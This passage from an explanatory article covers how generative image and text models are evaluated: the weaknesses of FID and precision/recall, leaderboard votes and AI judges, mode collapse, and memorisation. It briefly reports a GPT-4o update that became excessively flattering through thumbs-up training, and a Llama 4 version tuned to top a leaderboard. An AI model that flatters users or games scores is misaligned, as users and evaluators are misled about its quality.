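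The Inception Score, which is older than FID, uses the same network. For each generated picture, the network assigns probabilities to 1,000 categories. The score is calculated by taking the KL divergence between each picture's probabilities and the average over all generated pictures, then exponentiating the mean of these divergences. It is high when each picture clearly belongs to one category and the batch spans many categories. It doesn't compare the batch with real pictures, so a model that produced one convincing picture per category would get nearly the maximum.

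The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) adds the average similarity between pairs of real pictures to the average similarity between pairs of generated pictures, then subtracts twice the average similarity between real and generated pictures. It measures similarity with a cubic polynomial of the features, so it detects some differences that FID misses, such as lopsidedness. But it is still 0 for the bell curve in the example above, because the two distributions first differ in the average of the fourth power, which is 1 for the data and 3 for the bell curve.

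### When people disagreed with FID

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested FID against human judgement in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. They generated 100,000 pictures from each of 41 models across four image collections (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedrooms and faces). More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. In each trial, a participant saw one picture, either generated or from the training set, and decided whether it was real. A model counted as more realistic the more often participants mistook its pictures for real ones.

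Diffusion models produced the most realistic pictures on three of the four collections and tied with GANs on faces, but FID often ranked the GANs higher. FID also measures diversity, which people cannot judge from a single picture, but diversity did not explain the disagreement. Within ImageNet categories, the diversity of GigaGAN's pictures was much further from that of the real data than most diffusion models' was, yet GigaGAN had a better FID.

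Much of the problem came from the features. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture influenced FID, and in portraits these were usually outside the face. They kept the Fréchet formula but took the features from DINOv2, a network trained on a large and varied set of unlabelled pictures. The resulting scores agreed much better with people's judgements. Changing the formula made little difference, since the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance used in KID ranked models almost identically when computed from the same features.

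### Better than real photographs

Better features do not help detect differences that the mean and covariance do not capture. Chen started with random noise and adjusted the pixels of 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for real photographs that were not in the reference set. KID also failed to detect the problem.

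The experiment favoured the noise, because Chen tuned it to the same photographs that served as the reference and because even real photographs score badly when there are only 512 of them. Still, the result shows that optimising FID alone can produce images that look nothing like photographs.

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) optimised FID directly in working generators. Researchers had considered this impractical because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of pictures, too many to generate at every training step. Yang and colleagues kept running averages of the features, so each step needed only 1,024 new pictures. One model's FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81, and a larger model reached 0.72. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which generators do not train on, score 1.68. Many other recent generators also have reported scores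 of about 1.5 or less. By this measure, pictures from all these generators match the training photographs better than new photographs from the same source do.

Scores from other feature networks can differ greatly from FID. Yang and colleagues calculated the Fréchet distance with six networks, divided each distance by that of the validation photographs, and averaged the results, so real photographs score 1. The model with an FID of 0.81 scored 10.8, and the best model in the comparison scored 1.89. The researchers judged that optimising features from newer networks gave objects better structure, even where FID rose as high as 7.7. In one run that used outdated averages, FID improved from 3.31 to 1.22 while the six-network score worsened from 13.7 to 17.7.

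Yang and colleagues also asked people to choose between two pictures at a time. Participants preferred pictures from generators optimised on three networks at once to those from the original generators, so this kind of training can bring real improvements. But they still chose real photographs more often than pictures from the best generator.

The choice of real pictures also affects the score. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally produced better pictures, according to ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences. FID also improved when the reference pictures were faces, but it worsened with ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K, three collections of varied subjects. With these collections, FID tracked the variety of the output more closely than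 its realism. The score still depended on the reference set when Lee and Pak switched to KID or to DINOv2 features.

One generator and six collections are a narrow basis for a general rule, and ImageReward is only a substitute for human judgement. Still, the experiment shows that FID can get worse when a developer makes pictures look better.

### Separate scores for fidelity and diversity

Precision measures whether a model produces poor pictures, and recall measures whether it produces too few kinds of picture. A single number cannot separate these failures. In the most common version, researchers draw a ball around each real picture in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the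 generated pictures.

Each ball extends to a picture's kth nearest neighbour, so an isolated picture gets a huge ball, which can make bad output score well. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two alternatives based on balls around real pictures. Density is the average number of balls each generated picture falls into, divided by k. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated picture. If the real and generated distributions are identical, density averages 1, and coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ in equally large samples, or about 0.97 for k = 5.

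Suppose the real data are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, and k is 2. The second-nearest neighbour of 20 is 2, so the ball around 20 stretches from 2 to 38.

| Generated numbers | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29, 30, 31 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| −50, 50, 60 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The numbers around 30 get perfect precision even though they are far from every real data point, and density only partly corrects this. The widely scattered numbers −50, 50 and 60 get perfect recall because the balls around them are so large. Coverage avoids this error, but it is also perfect for the last set, which contains nothing near 20.

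Coverage can be too high because one generated item may fall into many balls. *CADMA* (2026) addresses this by matching each generated item with at most one real item and limiting the size of the balls. In tests with a known correct answer, coverage was wrong by 0.21 on average and CADMA's score by 0.03. An earlier fix, ClippedCoverage, was almost as accurate.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six fidelity scores and six diversity scores on simple artificial data. In some checks, they moved one bell curve away from another or removed clusters from the generated data one by one. All twelve scores failed many checks. Density, a fidelity score, did best, passing 18 of 30, while no diversity score passed more than 13.

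None of the twelve reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Suppose real and generated items have 1,000 features, each following a standard bell curve. The squared distance between two random items is then about 2,000, typically varying by about 90 between pairs. Shifting one feature of every generated item by 5 adds 25 to the squared distance between a real and a generated item, which is hard to detect against that variation. Yet a detector that used this feature alone would almost always tell real items from generated ones.

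Räisä and colleagues acknowledge that their data are much simpler than real data, but argue that a score that fails on simple cases is unlikely to work on complex ones. They conclude that none of these scores can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. The failures matter less when researchers compare two versions of the same model, because some of the errors may cancel out.

Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, constructed an example where almost all of these scores fail at once. The real data are the five corners of a pentagon. The generated data are the corners of a slightly larger, rotated pentagon, plus a point at the centre. The two sets have no point in common, but with k = 1, precision, recall and coverage are all a perfect 1. Each ball around a real corner reaches the centre and the two nearest generated corners. Density is 2.5, well above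 the 1 expected for identical distributions. The Fréchet distance is 0 because the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

Vashist and colleagues then tested real photographs. They compressed 5,000 pictures with a VAE, added increasing amounts of noise to the codes and decoded them, which visibly damaged the pictures. Precision and recall both stayed at 1.00 throughout, and density fell only from 1.21 to 1.18. The test is somewhat harsh, because every damaged picture had its own undamaged original in the reference set, so it could easily stay inside that original's ball. Still, the result shows that visibly damaged pictures can get perfect precision.

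The value of k also affects the results. Vashist and colleagues found that one generator's precision rose from 0.52 at k = 1 to 0.78 at k = 3 and 0.99 at k = 50, so a precision figure means very little unless k is reported with it.

### The case for keeping FID

*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of combining diffusion models, describes automated scores as an essential and reproducible baseline where large human studies are impractical. FID takes little compute, and researchers can use it to compare a new model with almost a decade of published results. It also detects large failures. When Vashist and colleagues removed half of ImageNet's categories from a set of real photographs, FID rose from 0.76 to 7.80. It reached 35.46 when only a tenth of the categories remained.

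In another of their tests, 100 of the 1,000 categories gradually grew to make up 90 per cent of the set. FID rose to 26.64, while recall improved slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740. Chen found that FID also correctly ranked four settings of a face generator that reduce variety to make the pictures cleaner.

A ten-point gap in FID under identical conditions is worth taking seriously, but small gaps between good models are not. StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 have nearly equal FIDs, 2.09 and 1.92, but their Fréchet distances are 318 and 109 when computed with DINOv2 features.

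A low FID does not show that a model has learned the full distribution, because a model can also achieve one by copying training images. Vashist and colleagues drew 10,000 real photographs from ImageNet's training set, less than 1 per cent of the total, and obtained an FID of 4.13. A lookup table of these photographs could therefore score better than BigGAN, an older generator with an FID of 6.67.

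The evidence does not yet justify giving the proposed replacements the same role. Vashist and colleagues recommend Chamfer distance, which measures how far each generated picture is from the nearest real one (fidelity) and how far each real picture is from the nearest generated one (coverage). It detected the damaged photographs and the difference between the pentagons. But the argument that it ranks current generators better rests largely on its own results. A fast generator called Priming-L beats DiT-XL/2 on FID and on the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, while DiT-XL/2 has better Chamfer fidelity and coverage. Vashist and colleagues did not test these rankings against human votes. A generator that copied real pictures would also get a perfect Chamfer fidelity score, since every generated picture would be at distance zero from a real one.

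Chen's alternative, ZID, combines six statistics and can often show whether generated data are too concentrated or too spread out. It detected a wider range of artificial changes than the other scores, although some of those scores were better at detecting particular changes. It also comes with a significance test, which found a significant difference in all seven comparisons of BigGAN and a small diffusion model with real photographs. This is expected because no current generator matches its data exactly. The test can establish that a difference exists, but a developer also needs to know whether the difference matters.

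The most sensible practice in research on image generators is to report FID together with a Fréchet distance based on newer features, separate measures of fidelity and diversity, and a comparison by human raters. A developer who optimises one of these should judge the result by the others.

### Votes, preference models and AI judges

Distances between distributions are poorly suited to evaluating commercial chatbots and image generators. Users make requests that no reference set contains, and they want a good response to their own request rather than a representative sample of what exists. Developers therefore rely heavily on preferences between outputs.

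On public leaderboards, a visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers then convert the votes into ratings. In a common method, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them. The ratings are averages over the people who vote and the prompts they choose, so the top-ranked model can still be worse than others for a particular job.

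Votes are slow to collect, so developers also train preference models, such as ImageReward, to predict them. A preference model scores each response. It is trained on pairs in which people have chosen a winner, and training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. Developers can also use an AI judge, a general-purpose model that receives the prompt, the responses and written criteria. Both are fast enough to use while training a generative model, but their errors matter more there because training can reinforce outputs that they overrate.

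Human ratings depend on the question people are asked. Stein and colleagues asked whether a picture was real, so an ordinary snapshot could do well. People asked to choose the better of two pictures may prefer a polished image that no camera would have produced. People comparing texts may reward confidence and neat formatting while missing a factual error. Preferences therefore measure appeal, which only partly overlaps with fidelity and accuracy.

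A vote on a single response also cannot measure variety. Stein and colleagues tested a version of DiT with strong guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow their category label more closely. People mistook its pictures for real ones more often than those of the standard version, but the pictures within each category were much less varied. Optimising for votes can reduce variety further. If 60 per cent of voters prefer one style and 40 per cent another, a model wins the most votes by using the first style every time.

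Optimising for a distance such as FID instead can make images less appealing, and neither FID nor ImageReward is a safe target on its own. Lee and Pak cite a 2025 experiment in which the generator setting with the lowest FID could produce the worst images according to ImageReward.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The same month, Meta took second place on a leading chatbot leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower.

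Selection can inflate a rating even without such tuning. Suppose a company privately tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each rating by 8 points. The version with the highest rating will appear about 15 points better than it is. A new round of votes on that version would remove this advantage.

AI judges tend to be biased towards longer answers, text that resembles their own output and, in some cases, whichever answer comes first. Running each comparison in both orders corrects for the last bias. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

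An FID computed on individual video frames ignores their order, so shuffling the frames of every clip would not change it. Features from a network trained on video can capture motion, but a Fréchet distance based on them still compares only means and covariances. Human voters easily notice flicker and impossible movements, but votes on clips of a few seconds provide no evidence about whether a character or a room stays consistent over several minutes.

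### Rare and harmful outputs

Distances and ratings are averages, so rare outputs hardly affect them. Suppose a feature of the real data follows a standard bell curve, and the model matches it except that one output in 1,000 lies about ten standard deviations away. The one-dimensional formula gives an FID of about 0.0025. Shifting every output of a perfectly matched model by a twentieth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice, gives about the same FID.

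Ratings are just as insensitive to rare failures. If a model normally wins half its votes against a rival, but one in 1,000 of its responses is dangerous and loses every vote, its rating falls by about a third of a point.

Harmful output can leave a model's score unchanged or improve it. If the reference set contains violent pictures, a model that never produces any may get a slightly worse FID. When users vote between two chatbots' answers, a chatbot that gives clear instructions in response to a dangerous request may beat one that refuses, because the person who made the request is also the judge.

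An evaluation based on ImageNet's categories includes no prompts for sexual images of real people, so its score is no evidence about how the model would respond to one. Even where harmful outputs can occur by chance, an evaluation may be too small to contain any. If an output occurs once in a million images, there is a 95 per cent chance that a batch of 50,000 won't include it. A user who wants that output can keep trying, and can choose prompts that make it far more likely.

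## Why do models lose variety, and how can the loss be found?

Mode collapse means a model's outputs cover only part of the variety in its data, or concentrate on a few answers. GANs, diffusion models and chatbots all lose variety, but for different reasons.

### Eight clusters on a ring

The discriminator in a GAN scores each picture on its own, so the generator gains nothing directly by covering more of the data.

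Researchers often study the result on a toy data set, which *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) also uses. The real data are points in a plane, in eight Gaussian clusters arranged around a circle of radius 2. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.02, so wide gaps separate them. If the discriminator scores the top cluster slightly above the others, the generator does best by sending every output there. The top cluster then holds an eighth of the real points and all of the generated ones, so the best discriminator, p / (p + q), lowers its score to (1/8) / (1/8 + 1), or one ninth. The other seven clusters, which contain no generated points, score 1. The generator moves all its output to one of those, and the cycle starts again. In the experiment, the generated points did stay together and jump from cluster to cluster indefinitely.

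GAN training can cause collapse because each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) instead trained the generator against a discriminator simulated several updates ahead. Each test image combined three handwritten digits, one per colour channel, giving 1,000 possible combinations. Simulating more updates helped the generator produce more of these combinations. But reasonably large networks produced all 1,000 even without this method, so collapse is not inevitable.

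A loss of variety can also be too subtle for the discriminator to detect. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) starts from an earlier theoretical result that, if a discriminator has size n, a generator with only about n log n / ε² different pictures can come within ε of the best possible training score. Such a generator might copy nothing from the training set and appear to have trained successfully.

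### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang looked for this problem in real GANs with the help of the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. Duplicates in a small sample therefore give an idea of how many possibilities exist. If a model has N equally likely outputs, the chance that a batch of M contains a duplicate is about

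1 − exp(−M² / 2N)

Setting this probability to one half gives N = M² / (2 ln 2). If half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate, the model has roughly 115,000 equally likely outputs.

Generated pictures are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. Software picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person checks whether any are near-duplicates. Arora and Zhang ran this test on many batches from a GAN trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. At least half of the batches of 400 contained a near-duplicate, as did 90 per cent of the batches of 640, which implies that the GAN could produce about 89,000 distinct pictures, fewer than half the number it was trained on.

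Another GAN design needed batches of 1,000 before duplicates became likely, which suggests it could produce about 720,000 different faces. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 needed 500 pictures of aeroplanes but only 50 of cars or frogs, equivalent to about 1,800 different cars. The closest training photographs looked quite different from the duplicates, so the GANs lacked variety rather than copying their training data. Variety also grew with discriminator size before levelling off, in line with the theory.

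The formula assumes that the outputs are independent and equally likely. Borji notes the second assumption, which can fail badly. If one picture makes up 10 per cent of a model's output, a batch of 20 will contain it at least twice about 61 per cent of the time, however varied the rest are. Arora and Zhang reply that such a concentration is itself a failure. The test estimates the inverse of the collision probability, which is the chance that two random outputs match. This inverse equals the number of distinct outputs only if they are equally common.

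The result also depends on what people count as the same picture. If the software misses some duplicates, the estimate comes out too high. The test does not work on blurry pictures, so Arora and Zhang could not apply it to faces from a VAE. Among generated bedrooms, most of the highly similar pairs were failed pictures with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples.

The test needs no real pictures, unlike recall, and it can detect a shortage of variety from relatively few generated ones. Even a model with a billion equally likely outputs would produce a duplicate in half of all batches of about 37,000 pictures.

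### Cleaner pictures, fewer kinds

Training pushes diffusion models to cover all their data, and much of the loss of variety comes later, when people use them. The usual cause is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to trade diversity for quality. At each denoising step, the network estimates the clean picture twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

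guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

At w = 1 this is simply the estimate with the prompt. A larger w favours pictures that fit the prompt unmistakably. In the ideal case, the sampler would draw from a distribution proportional to

q(x | prompt) × q(prompt | x)^(w − 1)

where the second factor is the probability of inferring the prompt from the picture. Suppose half of a model's pictures for "dog" are close-ups, with a probability of 0.9 that a classifier recognises the dog, and half show a distant dog in a park, with a probability of 0.3. At w = 4, the odds in favour of close-ups are 3³, or 27 to 1. The parks fall from half of the pictures to less than 4 per cent.

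Real samplers do not follow this formula exactly and can lose even more variety. Karras, Aittala and colleagues showed this in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024), using artificial data shaped like a branching tree. Without guidance, a small model scattered many points outside the branches, the equivalent of broken pictures. Guidance at w = 4 removed these points but also left whole branches empty. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising w from 3.5 to 7.5 in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered both recall and the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a batch contains.

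Some of this loss is avoidable. Karras and colleagues replaced the estimate made without the prompt with one from a smaller, less-trained version of the model that received the same prompt. The weaker model makes similar but larger errors, so moving away from its estimate corrects errors without favouring the most obvious dogs. The method requires a second network, but it kept all the branches on the artificial data and achieved a record FID of 1.25 on ImageNet for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels.

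### How a small reward gap becomes a large one

Post-training turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reward training, a preference model or an automatic checker then scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward alone would favour giving the single best-scoring answer every time, a flaw that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls distribution collapse. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If q₀ is the distribution of answers before reward training, q the distribution afterwards and r(y) the reward for answer y, training maximises

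average of r(y) over q − β · KL(q‖q₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

q\*(y) = q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log[q\*(y)/q₀(y)] + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves

β log Z − β · KL(q‖q\*)

The first term is a constant, and the KL divergence is zero only when q = q\*, so q\* is the optimum. Reward training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.1 if β is 1, by 2.7 if β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.01.

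The penalty is weak because it averages over the model's own outputs, so it increases very little when the model stops giving some answers. If the model drops half of everything q₀ would have produced, the divergence rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.01, this subtracts 0.007 from the reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of one in 22,000 has effectively disappeared. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that with common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimum itself puts most of its probability on a few answers. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not reliably help.

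Mild preferences among raters are enough to create a gap. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one style to another, a standard preference model gives that style an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β = 0.1, two styles that were equally common before training end up at odds of about 58 to 1, so the preferred style makes up about 98 per cent of the output.

A gap in reward can also arise between equally good answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a typicality bias in preference data, meaning that raters systematically favour familiar text. For example, if familiarity adds α log q₀(y) to an answer's reward, the optimal probabilities of equally good answers are proportional to q₀(y)^(1 + α/β). If α equals β, this squares the original probabilities before rescaling them, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The penalised objective amplifies any gap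 in reward, and raters' preference for familiar text helps determine which answers gain probability.

Both explanations concern an optimum that real training may never reach, and neither covers supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward.

### A tree, a word, a metaphor

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They put 100 of these to more than 70 language models and drew 50 answers per request from each model. They used a text-embedding network to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity between answers, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and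 GPT-4o, which come from competing companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group seemed to favour a weaver.

These similarities are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers score 0.1 to 0.2, but caution that this is not a matched baseline because the answers come from different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 per cent in one of the original tests. The convergence is therefore real, but much smaller than the comparison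 with random pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the content of 2,150 time metaphors from the original study. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent, so there was one dominant metaphor rather than two. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers to the same requests, we cannot tell whether models are more repetitive than people. The researchers tried to collect such answers from paid participants, but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

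*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem with embeddings by counting exact matches. It gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word answers. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees named. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, a single word made up at least 80 per cent of the answers.

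For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers American students gave when surveys asked them to list examples. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

| Answer | Share of model answers | Share of students' first answers |
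|---|---|---|
| Tree: oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit: orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Occupation: doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country: United States | 0.2% | 66% |

This comparison is inexact because the students wrote long lists in about 2004, whereas the models gave single words. Adding answers from a broader population would probably widen the gap, though, because the students had so much in common. Models that avoided the most common answer also tended to agree on the second most common. Mustard made up 91 per cent of their condiment answers other than ketchup.

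The census also gives reason to doubt that reward training is the main cause. OLMo 3.1 32B is an open model with published versions from each stage of its training. Before post-training, 23 per cent of its answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 54 per cent, and the two later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, raised it only to 57. The base models in the study already favoured the most common answers. Given a short list of common answers, they ranked the most common one first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. In other model families the largest loss of variety comes during preference training, so the reward formula describes one of several causes.

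### When one answer is enough

About a quarter of the requests that Jiang and colleagues classified had only one valid answer. Ideally, a model gives that answer every time, and it should refuse dangerous requests just as consistently. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that post-training narrows behaviour on purpose, to make good responses reliable. A narrow default is also acceptable where tastes differ, provided users can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, but should change it for a vegan.

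Dierking and colleagues tested whether that ability survives fine-tuning. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of six values, one side at a time. Early in the first pass through the training data, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to take the other side, and a weaker KL penalty made this worse.

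In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer belonged to the other side. Llama's ability to do this and to follow the instruction both fell to nearly zero. A small amount of further training on identification questions alone brought both above 90 per cent and left the default answers mostly unchanged, so the knowledge was still recoverable. The original training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial developers mix many goals, so the experiment cannot show how much flexibility commercial models have lost. It does show that a developer who checks only the default answers would miss the damage.

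Some models produce too much variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the collision probability of a model's answers, which is the chance that two of them match, and divided it by that of human answers. A ratio above 1 means too little variety. Exact matches are rare in computer programs, so for those they used the average similarity of the programs' structure instead. Two Gemma models wrote programs that varied less than those of human programmers, and two Qwen models wrote programs that varied more. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

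### Judges, second opinions and polls

Lost variety can turn a statistical tendency into a stereotype. Bloomberg's 2023 analysis of Stable Diffusion found that women appeared in about 3 per cent of the model's pictures of judges, although about 34 per cent of American judges were women. Skewed training pictures and guidance could both contribute to such a gap. Adding variety everywhere can also make pictures inaccurate, because some groups really were uniform. In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of pictures of people after its output had included racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War.

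Similarity between models also weakens the common safeguard of having a second system check the first. Two models that each err on 5 per cent of questions will both be wrong on only one question in 400 if their errors are independent, but the second model adds nothing if they always err together. The census can't show which case is closer to the truth, because naming the same tree is not an error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured errors directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options and random errors, the figure would be about 33 per cent.

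Researchers have also begun to use language models as simulated survey respondents, and loss of variety distorts the results. Suppose 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a group choose the three answers to a question, while a model playing a member of that group gives those answers probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent. Two people picked at random from the group would give the same answer 38 per cent of the time. Two simulated people would do so about 67 per cent of the time, or 1.75 times as often. The simulated poll would identify the most popular answer correctly but greatly overstate how much the group agrees.

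Skobelev and colleagues made this comparison for four small models on three large surveys, matching the models to real groups by characteristics such as age, sex and region. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a median ratio close to 1. They also cite a benchmark of 15 models and seven surveys that found the same compression of opinion.

### Getting variety back

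Fine-tuning on real answers largely corrected the simulated respondents. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 on all three surveys. But fine-tuning on too little data could make a model worse. The model that started closest to the human level reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

Changing the prompt is easier. Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers with a probability for each, so that it describes a distribution instead of giving only its most likely answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did no better than asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o to a set of simple questions, asking for all the answers covered 92.8 per cent of the valid ones, and the original version of Zhang and colleagues' method covered 77.6 per cent.

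Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Asking for something unusual can also produce a new cliché. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78 per cent of the answers.

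Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, observed the same displacement in 44,782 stories by 20 models, which kept reusing names such as Elara and Elias. Banning the overused names made new ones repeat and more than halved the share of names that real people have. In a better method, the model wrote the story with blanks for the names and proposed several sets of names, and a program that counted earlier names chose among them. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent, which is like going from about 14 equally common names to 250. Most names remained about as natural as before. The method needs one more model call than filling in the blanks directly, and it controls only names, not plots.

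Developers can also change the reward. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a term that favours variety across a batch of generated pictures. At the same reward, one version increased diversity by 17 per cent and training time by 1 per cent, while another increased diversity by 9 per cent and training time by 7 per cent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward for each output by the model's current probability of producing it. This reduces the reward for common outputs, so the model produces each output in proportion to its original reward.

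For opinions, Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear, and penalise the model for departing from that mix. In preliminary tests, this moved the answers closer to the chosen mix while reward training for a different value continued. The developer still has to choose the mix and accept a lower reward wherever raters prefer one side.

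## When does a model reproduce its training data?

A model that copies its training data can still produce varied, realistic output. Researchers usually count a passage of text as an exact copy when at least 50 tokens match word for word, since a match of that length is very unlikely by chance. A near copy changes small details, such as a few words or part of a picture. Imitation borrows a style or subject but no particular passage or picture. When Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones* in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), it wrote scenes with the novel's characters and events in different words. They did not count this as copying.

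Scores for realism reward copying, so detecting it requires a separate comparison with the training set.

### Why copies are hard to find

The usual check is to show generated pictures beside their nearest neighbours, the training pictures with the smallest pixel-by-pixel distance. Theis and colleagues tested this on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They cropped each one to 28 by 28 pixels, moved the crop diagonally by one to four pixels, and searched the original crops for the shifted picture's nearest neighbour. In their examples, a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different photograph the nearest, although the picture looked almost the same. A model that stored slightly shifted training pictures could therefore pass the check.

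Pixel distance also causes false alarms. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, found that nearly all the apparent copies from their CIFAR-10 models were blue skies or green landscapes, even with a strict threshold. They then compared each generated picture's distance to its nearest training picture with its average distance to the 50 nearest. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest neighbour, but it was about as close to many other skies. Another picture, at 0.07, was judged a copy because almost all other training pictures were more than 0.2 away.

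Stein and colleagues tested three automatic scores meant to isolate memorisation. All three responded to memorisation in a controlled experiment, but none reliably separated real models that copied a lot from those that copied little. Two of the scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced the training set with test pictures the models had never seen. These scores probably reflect picture quality and loss of variety instead.

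Stein and colleagues recommend using the adjusted distance to search directly for copies, although this is laborious. They found copies from most CIFAR-10 models, but no conclusive pixel-level copies from models trained on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of DiT-XL/2's pictures closely reproduced the content of an ImageNet photograph, but with different pixels. Their search was not designed to detect collages of several training pictures.

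### Pictures recovered from diffusion models

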